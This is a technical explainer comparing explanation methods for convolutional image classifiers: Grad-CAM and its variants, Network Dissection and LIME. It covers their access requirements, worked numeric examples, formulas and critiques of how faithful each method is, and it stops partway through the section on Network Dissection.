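# Explaining convolutional networks from inside or outside: Grad-CAM, Network Dissection and LIME compared

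## What a convolutional network exposes and what each kind of method uses

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly for images. It takes a photograph and returns a score for each category in its training data, such as "dog" or "keyboard". Training on labelled examples sets the network's internal numbers, often many millions of them, without anyone programming in a description of a dog. Reading those numbers reveals almost nothing about why the network labelled one photograph "dog" and another "cat".

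Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a network after it has been trained. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) turns a network's internal activity into a heatmap, the same size as the image, of the regions that counted towards a chosen category. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) also uses internal activity, but to label individual parts of the network with words such as "lamp". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It greys out pieces of the photograph and records how the prediction changes.

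### One photograph, layer by layer

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) examines a network that is small by present standards but typical in layout. Its input is a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters, each with a 7 by 7 grid of weights for each of three colours, which makes 147 weights per filter. The computer multiplies each pixel value in one patch of the image by the corresponding weight in a filter, adds up the products, and sets the total to zero if it is negative (the "ReLU" step). It then shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image.

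A filter applied at every position is called a *unit* or *channel*. Its totals are *activations*, and they form a grid called the unit's *feature map* for this photograph. In the first layer, each feature map measures 110 by 110. A pooling step keeps only the largest activation in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, again moving two positions at a time, which reduces each map to 55 by 55. The second layer's filters run over all 96 of these smaller maps at once, and the process continues through five convolutional layers.

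After the fifth convolutional layer, one more pooling step shrinks the grid to 6 by 6, which gives 9,216 numbers across the 256 units. Two "fully connected" layers of 4,096 units each follow, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before it. The final layer produces one *class score* for each of 1,000 categories, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

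The table below follows the grid up through the layers, showing it before pooling. The two columns of pixel distances are calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths. The descriptions in the last column come from Zeiler and Fergus, except those for the first layer, which come from a review by Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

| Layer | Units | Grid | Pixels between neighbouring positions | Width of the image patch behind one position | What units respond to |
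|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 110 × 110 | 2 | 7 | edges and lines |
| 2 | 256 | 26 × 26 | 8 | 27 | corners, combinations of edge and colour |
| 3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 16 | 75 | textures, mesh patterns, text |
| 4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 16 | 107 | dog faces, birds' legs |
| 5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 16 | 139 | whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

Every pooling step and every filter that moves more than one position at a time reduces the number of positions, so 50,176 pixels end up as 169 grid cells. The image patch behind each cell also widens with depth. A filter in layer 5 combines cells of layer 4 that already cover 107 pixels each, so its own patch is 139 pixels wide. That is well over half the width of the image, enough for a whole dog's head. A late unit can therefore respond to objects and parts while its feature map still records roughly where they are. The location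 is only rough because an activation in one cell may depend on pixels as much as 69 to the left or right of its centre.

Bau and colleagues found the same progression when they labelled units automatically. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers of the networks they examined, and more detectors of objects and parts appeared in the fifth. The fully connected layers that follow discard the spatial grid. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail, and Grad-CAM works there. In VGG, a widely used family of networks, it uses a 14 by 14 grid. In a ResNet, another type of network, heatmaps from shallower layers distinguished between classes much less well.

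A class's score and its probability can change independently. If a photograph gets scores of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for fox, softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If covering the cat lowers the cat score to 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probability of dog rises to 0.96. Grad-CAM starts from the score before softmax and LIME normally from the probability, so this difference alone can make them disagree about a photograph.

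The remaining quantity is the *gradient* of the dog score with respect to an activation, which is the rate at which the score would change if that activation rose slightly. With a gradient of 0.2, raising the activation by 0.1 would raise the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes gradients by working backwards from the score. In the network above, one backward pass as far as layer 5 yields 43,264 gradients, one for each cell of each feature map. Because gradients measure the effect of small changes, a gradient can be close to zero even for a feature whose complete removal would ruin the prediction.

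### Three levels of access

An explanation method may have access to only a network's outputs, to its outputs and activations, or to its gradients as well. Someone with the model file can usually get all three, but a customer who sends photographs to a remote service and gets labels back has only the outputs.

LIME uses only the network's outputs. It fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of one photograph, and Ribeiro and colleagues allow each output to be a probability or just a yes or no. Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, uses activations, which it gets by running images forwards through the network. It needs no gradients or further training, but it does need a large collection of images in which people have marked the objects, materials and colours. Grad-CAM needs both activations and gradients, because it uses the gradients to weight the feature maps. It takes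 little computation, with one forward and one partial backward pass per image.

Two common terms in the literature describe this difference. Aysel and colleagues define a *model-agnostic* method as one that requires only test inputs and the prediction function, and so works on any model. A *model-specific* method depends on the parts of a particular family of models. Grad-CAM and Network Dissection are model-specific because they need convolutional feature maps.

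### Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method

A perturbation method changes parts of the input and records how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. A sharp drop in probability means the covered patch mattered. If the probability of "dog" is 0.80 for the original photograph, 0.25 with the face covered and 0.78 with a patch of lawn covered, the heatmap shows a drop of 0.55 at the face and 0.02 on the lawn.

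The method needs one forward pass for each position of the square. A 32-pixel square moving 16 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has 13 positions in each direction, which makes 169 passes. Covering one patch at a time also misses evidence that occurs twice. In a photograph with two dogs, hiding either one may barely change the score, and the map then marks neither.

Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the total activity of a strongly responding feature map in the top convolutional layer as they moved the same grey square. The activity dropped when the square covered the structure that, on their account, excited the unit. This experiment changed the input and measured the effect inside the network. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) defines "input modification" methods by the change to the input, whether the effect is measured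 in the output or in intermediate layers.

### Access and perturbation are separate matters

Later writers have often treated the two distinctions as one. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) sorts most of the field into "gradient-based, model-specific" and "perturbation-based, model-agnostic" techniques. This division suits Grad-CAM and LIME well enough, but several well-known methods don't fit neatly into either group.

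Score-CAM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) keeps Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but obtains the weights without gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the region where the unit was active stays bright. It then runs the masked photograph through the network and sets the unit's weight by comparing the class score with the score for a baseline image. A layer of 256 units requires 256 masked photographs. Wang and colleagues distrusted gradients as weights. In their illustration, the feature map over an animal's head had the largest gradient weight of three (0.035, against 0.027 and 0.021), yet keeping only that region raised the target score least. One example does not show how common such cases are. Score-CAM perturbs the image and uses no gradients, but it still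 needs access to the network's activations to make its masks.

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, leave the photograph unchanged and remove feature maps inside the network, weighting each unit by how much its removal changes the class score. The explainer therefore has to be able to overwrite activations during a forward pass as well as read them. ReciproCAM, one of the newer methods in the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), also perturbs feature maps, one position at a time, and its developers report that it runs much faster than Score-CAM.

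The learned mask is the hardest method to place in the two-way division. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose blurring sharply lowers the class probability. Their mask is a grid of 28 by 28 values, enlarged to cover the image, and they adjust it over 300 steps of gradient descent. They call the method model-agnostic, and it is in the sense that it touches no intermediate layer and requires no change to the architecture. It does not meet the stricter definition, which allows only inputs and outputs, because each step needs the gradient of the output with respect to the mask. A service that returns only probabilities does not supply that gradient. An outsider could estimate it by slightly changing the 784 mask values one at a time, but this would take about 235,000 forward passes for a single photograph.

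A search that uses the network's gradients can find masks that exploit quirks of the network. One of Fong and Vedaldi's early masks, which used a constant fill, added sharp artificial shapes to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi added smoothness terms and small random shifts to suppress such artifacts.

In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020) combine feature maps, gradients and input masking. Their method, SISE, takes feature maps from several layers, discards those with non-positive average gradients, and turns the rest into masks for the input image. They acknowledge that this limits SISE to convolutional networks.

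| Method | Access it needs | What it perturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME | outputs | the image |
| Network Dissection | activations | nothing |
| Grad-CAM | activations and gradients | nothing |
| Score-CAM | outputs and activations | the image |
| Ablation-CAM | outputs and activations, with the ability to overwrite them | feature maps |
| Learned masks | outputs and gradients | the image |
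| SISE | outputs, activations and gradients | the image |

Review papers' labels don't reliably show which of these rows a method belongs in. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) lists Score-CAM among gradient-based methods, although it was designed to avoid gradients, and repeats the description of learned masks as model-agnostic. Anyone choosing a method has to check separately whether the quantities it needs are available and whether it feeds the network altered images unlike anything in the training data. Both checks apply to Score-CAM, which needs the network's internal activations and also runs the network on masked images.

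### Local and global explanations

Grad-CAM and LIME are *local* methods, which explain one prediction at a time. For a photograph that the network has labelled "bicycle", either method returns a set of regions in that photograph. Network Dissection is *global*. It compares a unit's strongest activations with human labels across a collection of images and reports the concept that fits best. For example, Bau and colleagues mention that unit 246 in an object-classification network detects bicycle wheels.

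Knowing this about unit 246 does not explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a bicycle, because the unit may have been inactive for that photograph, or active with little influence on the score. Conversely, a heatmap over the front wheel does not show whether any single unit specialises in wheels. So it makes little sense to ask whether Network Dissection is more accurate than LIME, but Grad-CAM and LIME can be compared directly, since both rank the regions of the same image for the same class.

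Examining enough local explanations can give a partial view of the whole model, and Ribeiro and colleagues provide a procedure for choosing a small, varied set to examine. They also warn that features that matter near one input may not matter to the model overall, and vice versa.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what the network computes. Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts the network's responses, and measure its faithfulness by how accurate those predictions are. A local explanation's rule only has to hold for inputs close to the one being explained.

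*Plausibility* is how sensible an explanation looks to a person, and an explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Sakowicz cites a classifier that recognised horses only by a watermark. A faithful heatmap would highlight the watermark and look wrong to most viewers, while a heatmap covering the horse would look right but mislead them. Fong and Vedaldi tested a case in which a gradient-based method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck, which looks like reasonable evidence of a truck. When they perturbed a box over the bumper, the truck probability rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

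Selvaraju and colleagues see a tension between faithfulness and readability, since a complete description of the network would be perfectly faithful but unreadable. To test Grad-CAM's faithfulness, they used occlusion as a reference and checked whether Grad-CAM marked as important the same patches that changed the score when masked. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation averaged 0.254, where 1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 no relation. Three earlier methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220, and Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than they are. Still, 0.254 is weak agreement, and occlusion is an imperfect reference. As Abhishek and Kamath point out, the result of a perturbation holds for the exact region and modification tested, so a different patch size or fill could have produced a different reference map.

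## How to make and read a Grad-CAM heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) merges the feature maps of one convolutional layer into a single map for one class. Each feature map gets one weight, which estimates how much the class score depends on that unit. Selvaraju and colleagues make the map in six steps:

1. Choose a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last one.
2. Run the photograph through the network and keep the layer's feature maps.
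3. Run backpropagation from the class score, before softmax, to the chosen layer. This gives one gradient for each cell of each feature map.
4. Average the gradients of each feature map to get its weight.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero (the ReLU).
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring cells, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

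In symbols, steps 4 and 5 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\, \partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k}{Z}$$

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

where $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation of unit $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map (196 for a 14 by 14 grid).

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two units, A1 and A2, and a 2 by 2 grid.

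| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1, gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A2, activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A2, gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| After the ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the average gradients, 0.5 for A1 and −0.25 for A2. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 = 2 at the top left and −0.25 × 2 = −0.5 at the bottom right. The ReLU sets the −0.5 to 0, and rescaling turns the 2 into 1.

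The finished heatmap is bright in the top left and dark everywhere else. The bottom right looks the same as the two corners where neither unit was active, although the activity there lowered the class score. A dark region can therefore contain either evidence against the class or no evidence.

### How Grad-CAM reduces to CAM

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks with a particular ending. Such a network averages each of its last feature maps to a single number ("global average pooling") and computes the class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Leaving out the constant term, the score and the CAM map are

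$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}^k\right)$$

$$L^c_{\text{CAM}} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k$$

CAM takes its weights $w_k^c$ directly from the network's final layer, without gradients. Grad-CAM uses gradients to compute the same weights, up to a constant factor. If one activation of unit $k$ rises by a small amount, the unit's average rises by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score rises by $w_k^c/Z$ of it. Every cell of the feature map therefore has the same gradient, $w_k^c/Z$, so the average gradient, which Grad-CAM uses as the unit's weight, is also $w_k^c/Z$. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is the CAM map divided by $Z$, a constant that disappears when the map is rescaled. The only remaining difference is the ReLU, which the CAM formula lacks.

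The worked example fits this pattern because each unit's gradient is the same in all four cells. With $Z = 4$, the gradients 0.5 and −0.25 correspond to CAM weights of 2 and −1. The two units average 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Before the ReLU, the cells of the Grad-CAM map also add up to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. In a network that ends this way, each cell's value before the ReLU is its exact contribution to the class score.

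ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in global average pooling, but VGG has several fully connected layers after its last feature maps. The gradients of one unit in VGG can therefore differ from cell to cell, and their average may represent none of them well.

### What averaging the gradients can hide

Suppose A1 is the only map, still with 4 at the top left and zeros elsewhere, but its gradients are now 1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row. Their average is 0, so the weight is 0 and the heatmap is blank. Yet the top-left cell has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 1, so it contributes 4 to the score if the score is a weighted sum of the individual cells.

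Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, made this objection and proposed a remedy. HiResCAM omits the averaging step and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\right)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. In the example, HiResCAM puts 4 at the top left.

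Averaging can also cause the opposite error. Suppose a unit has activations of 4 at both the top left and the bottom right, and the gradient is 1 at the top left and 0 everywhere else. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both corners a value of 1, although small changes at the bottom right do not affect the score. HiResCAM gives the top left a value of 4 and the bottom right a value of 0.

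Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only locations that raise the class score, provided that the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the map comes from the last convolutional layer. In that case the gradients are the final layer's weights, and HiResCAM's products are the terms the network adds up to get the score. The proof does not cover VGG, which has more than one fully connected layer. For networks with global average pooling, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer, so the objection does not apply there.

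To measure the difference, the researchers modified a ResNet and a DenseNet so that each ended in one fully connected layer without pooling. On photographs of 20 kinds of object, Grad-CAM's average distance from the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's distance was zero, but this follows from the proof, so it isn't independent evidence. The researchers also asked 42 crowd workers to compare 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object, so the less faithful map often looked better. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM map as bigger in 71 per cent of answers and the HiResCAM map in 14 per cent. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

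Independent support comes from Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They took a VGG-like network, permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower nine of the fourteen rows in its last feature maps to the next layer, and then trained it. The bottom 54 rows of pixels in the photograph, 24 per cent of its area, therefore could not affect the output. The network still had the correct class among its top five for 87.0 per cent of test images. Grad-CAM nevertheless highlighted parts of the strip that the network could not use. The gradients in the disconnected rows are exactly zero, but Grad-CAM averages them with the gradients in the rows above and multiplies the whole feature map by that average.

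Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image patch is not completely black, including in the part the network ignores. The theorem covers only untrained networks with one layer after the convolutions, but the experiment shows that the error can also happen in a trained network. It doesn't show how often the error happens, because few real networks have a built-in blind strip.

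Cai (2025) comes closest to a reply in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*. Cai treats the positions in the grid as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the class score. A player's Shapley value is its average contribution to the payoff over every order in which the players could join. If the score changes in proportion to the activations, a position's Shapley value equals its HiResCAM value before the ReLU. Cai argues for averaging because the gradients at single positions may be noisy or close to zero, while the activations are more dependable because they keep the spatial structure of the image, and one average weight per unit preserves more of that structure. Cai accepts that the map may then no longer divide up the score correctly.

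Noise is a fair reason to smooth gradients, but it does not justify averaging in the experiment with the masked network, where the relevant gradients were exactly zero and averaging replaced them with nonzero values. Anyone explaining a network without global average pooling can easily check for this problem by comparing the Grad-CAM map with a HiResCAM map. Both methods use the same activations and gradients, so any difference between the maps comes from the averaging.

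### Choosing the class, the layer and the ReLU

The starting score determines what the map explains. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a system that answers questions about photographs, and asked it for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for the answer "red" covered the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap. Grad-CAM can explain any output whose gradient can be computed, including a word in a caption. When a classifier makes a mistake, it helps to make one map for the predicted class and another for the correct class.

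Starting from the probability instead of the score changes the map. The gradient of the dog probability is the gradient of the dog score minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the class scores, with the result multiplied by the dog probability. A map made from the probability therefore mixes evidence for the dog with evidence against other classes. These gradients also shrink towards zero when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Cai proposes a target called ReST (residual softmax target-class), intended to overcome the limitations of both the score and the probability.

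Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps for "tiger cat" located the animal progressively worse as they moved to earlier layers of VGG-16 and the older AlexNet. The proof for HiResCAM does not extend to earlier layers either.

The ReLU greatly improves how well the map locates objects. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, removing it raised the share of wrongly located objects from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to negative cells, which tend to belong to other classes in the picture. Using the absolute values of the gradients lowered the error slightly, from 59.65 to 58.19 per cent, but the maps looked worse. Most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so confusing two classes hardly affects a map's score on this test.

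Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging recovers the evidence that the ReLU removes. In the worked example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and after the ReLU the map shows only 0.5 at the bottom right. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation because it marks the regions whose removal would raise the network's confidence in the class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the counterfactual map for "cat" should mark the dog.

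A blank map can have several causes. The gradients may cancel out, as in the example with 1 and −1, or all be close to zero. Every cell may also have a negative total, which the ReLU sets to zero. None of these means the network ignored the image. Inspecting the weights and the weighted sum before the ReLU shows which cause applies.

### Coarse maps and Guided Grad-CAM

In VGG, each cell of the 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a step of 16 pixels in the photograph. Enlarging the map makes it smooth but adds no detail, so the edge of a bright area may not match the outline of an object. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a system that outlines objects. It missed some thin bicycles, and they suspect the coarse grid was the reason. In another photograph, it outlined people's faces but missed their clothes, possibly because faces are the strongest evidence for "person".

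Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, with the output of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation carries gradients back to the pixels, but at each ReLU it keeps only positive gradients at positions with positive activations. On its own, it gives sharp pictures of edges and textures that look nearly the same whichever class is chosen. The multiplication keeps only the detail, such as a tiger cat's stripes, inside the region that Grad-CAM marks for the chosen class.

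Guided Grad-CAM's sharper picture is not necessarily more faithful. The method still depends on Grad-CAM for location, and Draelos and Carin cite earlier work in which it produced convincing pictures from networks with randomised weights. Plain Grad-CAM passed the same test.

### The map does not measure confidence

Rescaling sets the brightest cell to 1, whatever its original value. A map that peaks at 2 and another that peaks at 0.002 look the same if their patterns match, so readers cannot compare colours between two photographs, or between two classes in one photograph. When all the values are tiny, rescaling can also turn noise into a vivid heatmap.

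Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial image. They started with a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat, for which VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40. They then changed the pixels imperceptibly until the network labelled the image "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still located the dog, and the map for "tiger cat" still located the cat. They concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

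That conclusion is reasonable if the purpose is to find the dog. The maps suggest that units responding to the dog were still active in the last convolutional layer. But the test also shows that Grad-CAM can produce a convincing map for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. This is because backpropagation starts from the boxer score alone. The airliner score must exceed the boxer score by about 46 for the probabilities to be this far apart, but the boxer score itself may not have fallen much. Rescaling the map then removes any information that the size of its values might have given.

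Someone who saw only the boxer map would have no reason to suspect that the network had answered "airliner". Explaining that answer would require a map for "airliner", but the published example shows maps only for the two animals. A single photograph is little evidence for robustness in general, but the point about confidence does not depend on the number of photographs tested.

The values before rescaling do carry some information. In a separate test, Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a network's top five classes and rejected a class if its map's highest value fell below a threshold. Counting both correctly located objects and correctly rejected classes, Grad-CAM was right in 70.58 per cent of cases, and a rival method in 60.30 per cent. The highest raw value is therefore worth recording alongside the map, and the map should always appear with the class probability. *Class Activation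 Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* recommends that studies also state the network, layer, target, scaling and any threshold, because differences in these choices make published results hard to compare.

### The original evidence

The 2016 experiments that established Grad-CAM mostly used VGG-16 and AlexNet. One measured how well the maps located objects in ImageNet photographs. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells above 15 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. A prediction counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right.

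| Method | Location error, top prediction (%) | Location error, top five (%) | Classification error, top prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM on a modified VGG-16 | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |

Grad-CAM was slightly better than CAM at locating objects when scored on the top prediction and slightly worse when scored on the top five. CAM needed a modified and retrained network, which classified fewer images correctly. The figures imply that, among images whose top prediction was correct, CAM located the object in about 64 per cent and Grad-CAM in about 62 per cent. Grad-CAM's maps were no better at finding objects, but it had the advantage of working on the original, more accurate network.

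Location error is a poor measure of faithfulness because a faithful map can highlight areas outside the object, as with the horses and the watermark. In Draelos and Carin's experiments on the modified ResNet, Grad-CAM matched object outlines slightly better than HiResCAM, with an average IoU of 31.8 per cent against 29.1 per cent, even though HiResCAM was the method that exactly accounted for the network's score.

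Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could identify the class that a visualisation was meant to explain. They showed 43 crowd workers visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each one depicted. The workers answered correctly 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time, so guided backpropagation gave no useful information about the class and Guided Grad-CAM gave a modest amount.

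In a test of trust, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so workers showed most of their preference for VGG-16 even without Grad-CAM. Both studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, so they provide little evidence about how people read a plain Grad-CAM heatmap.

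The most useful example is a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine, but its accuracy was only 82 per cent on a more balanced test set, where it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90 per cent. In the published examples, the new classifier's maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

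Here the heatmaps led to a suspicion that could be tested by changing the data, and the result supported it. The maps showed only that the face region mattered. A person had to suggest that gender was the reason, and the errors and image counts supported that reading. The case does not show how much Grad-CAM contributed, because no comparison group worked without heatmaps and a simple audit of the training images might have found the same imbalance.

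### What newer variants change

Many variants keep the weighted sum of feature maps but change one of the other choices in the method. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, published in August 2026, reviews 57 methods in this family. It acknowledges that an average gradient can miss localised evidence, but does not include HiResCAM among the 57.

Finer-CAM (2025) starts from the difference between the chosen class's score and that of a similar class, instead of the chosen class's score alone. This helps to distinguish classes such as two bird species that share most of their features. The result depends on choosing a suitable class for comparison. DiffCAM (2025) compares the image's features with those of a set of reference images instead of using a class score, so its result depends on which reference images are used.

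Other methods change the weights. Cai's ShapleyCAM adds second-order derivatives, which describe how the gradients change as activations change. SSG-CAM (2026) also uses second-order gradients, but smooths them and automatically searches for the best combination of layers. This takes more computation. ScoreCAM++ (2025) modifies the gradient-free Score-CAM by replacing the usual rescaling of each feature map with a function that separates high activations from low ones more sharply.

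GFR-CAM (2025) produces several maps instead of one, so that the main object does not obscure a secondary one. MetaCAM (2026) combines the maps of several methods and keeps the regions on which they agree. The maps can agree and still be wrong, since methods that give each feature map a single weight can share the error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found.

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of feature maps by looking for a small set of units that preserves the network's top prediction when all the others are set to zero. Suppose there are eight units and only units 2 and 4 are needed. Switching off units 5 to 8 leaves the prediction unchanged, so the method discards them. Switching off either half of the remaining four changes the prediction, so it tests smaller groups, discards unit 1 and then unit 3, and stops when removing either remaining unit would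 change the prediction. It then weights each remaining unit's feature map by how much the class score falls when that unit is removed, and adds up the weighted maps. The method returns only one set of units, though another set might also have been enough.

When Khadka and colleagues kept only the parts of each image that DD-CAM highlighted, the network's confidence fell by an average of 0.161 across three VGG networks, compared with 0.191 for Grad-CAM, but DD-CAM took about 166 times as long. On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's maps overlapped radiologists' boxes with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.263, compared with 0.060 for Grad-CAM and 0.181 for the best competitor. DD-CAM was clearly better at finding what radiologists marked, but only about 31 per cent of the area it highlighted lay inside their boxes, and the overlap does not establish that the network used those regions.

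DD-CAM still gives each remaining feature map one weight for all its cells. If a map is needed because of its activity in one corner, the heatmap also shows its activity elsewhere, even where the network does not use it.

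## How to label a network's units with Network Dissection

Grad-CAM gives every unit in a layer a weight but doesn't show what each unit responds to. Network Dissection, a global method, identifies this using a collection of labelled images. If a unit's strongest activations overlap with lamps more than with any other labelled concept, and the overlap is large enough, the unit gets the label "lamp".

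### The Broden images

Bau and colleagues built the collection, called Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), by merging five existing ones. It has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories. The category totals below add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
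| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while the other labels apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left versus right, and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images.

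### The procedure

1. Run every Broden image through the network and keep the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. For each unit, collect its activations at all positions in all images, and find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the label masks by interpolation.
4. Set every pixel that reaches the threshold to 1 and every other pixel to 0. The pixels set to 1 are the unit's mask.
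5. Compute the IoU between the unit's mask and each concept over the whole dataset.
6. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. Otherwise leave the unit unlabelled.
7. Count the distinct concepts in the layer. Ten lamp detectors count once.

The score in step 5 is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit $k$ on image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$. The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as $c$, so a photograph that nobody labelled for texture does not affect a texture's score.

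The threshold in step 2 is strict. On a 13 by 13 grid, 0.5 per cent of the cells is less than one per image on average, so a unit's mask is empty for many images. The threshold is also relative to each unit's own activations, so every unit gets a mask covering about 0.5 per cent of the collection, whether its activations are large or tiny.

This limits the possible scores. If sky covers 10 per cent of all pixels, a mask covering 0.5 per cent can reach an IoU of at most 0.05, even if it lies entirely on sky. Looser thresholds therefore favour widespread concepts. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the threshold for two units, one sensitive to paintings and the other to horses. With a loose threshold, the best match for both was the colour brown. With thresholds stricter than 0.5 per cent, the method found fewer objects.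 Changing the 0.04 cut-off alters the number of detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of the networks stayed the same.

### What a "lamp" label means

Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels across the dataset, lamps cover 30,000, and the two overlap on 3,000. The union is 10,000 + 30,000 − 3,000 = 37,000 pixels, and the IoU is 3,000/37,000, or 0.081. This is about twice the cut-off, so the unit counts as a lamp detector if no other concept scores higher. Yet 70 per cent of the mask falls outside lamps, and the mask misses 90 per cent of lamp pixels.

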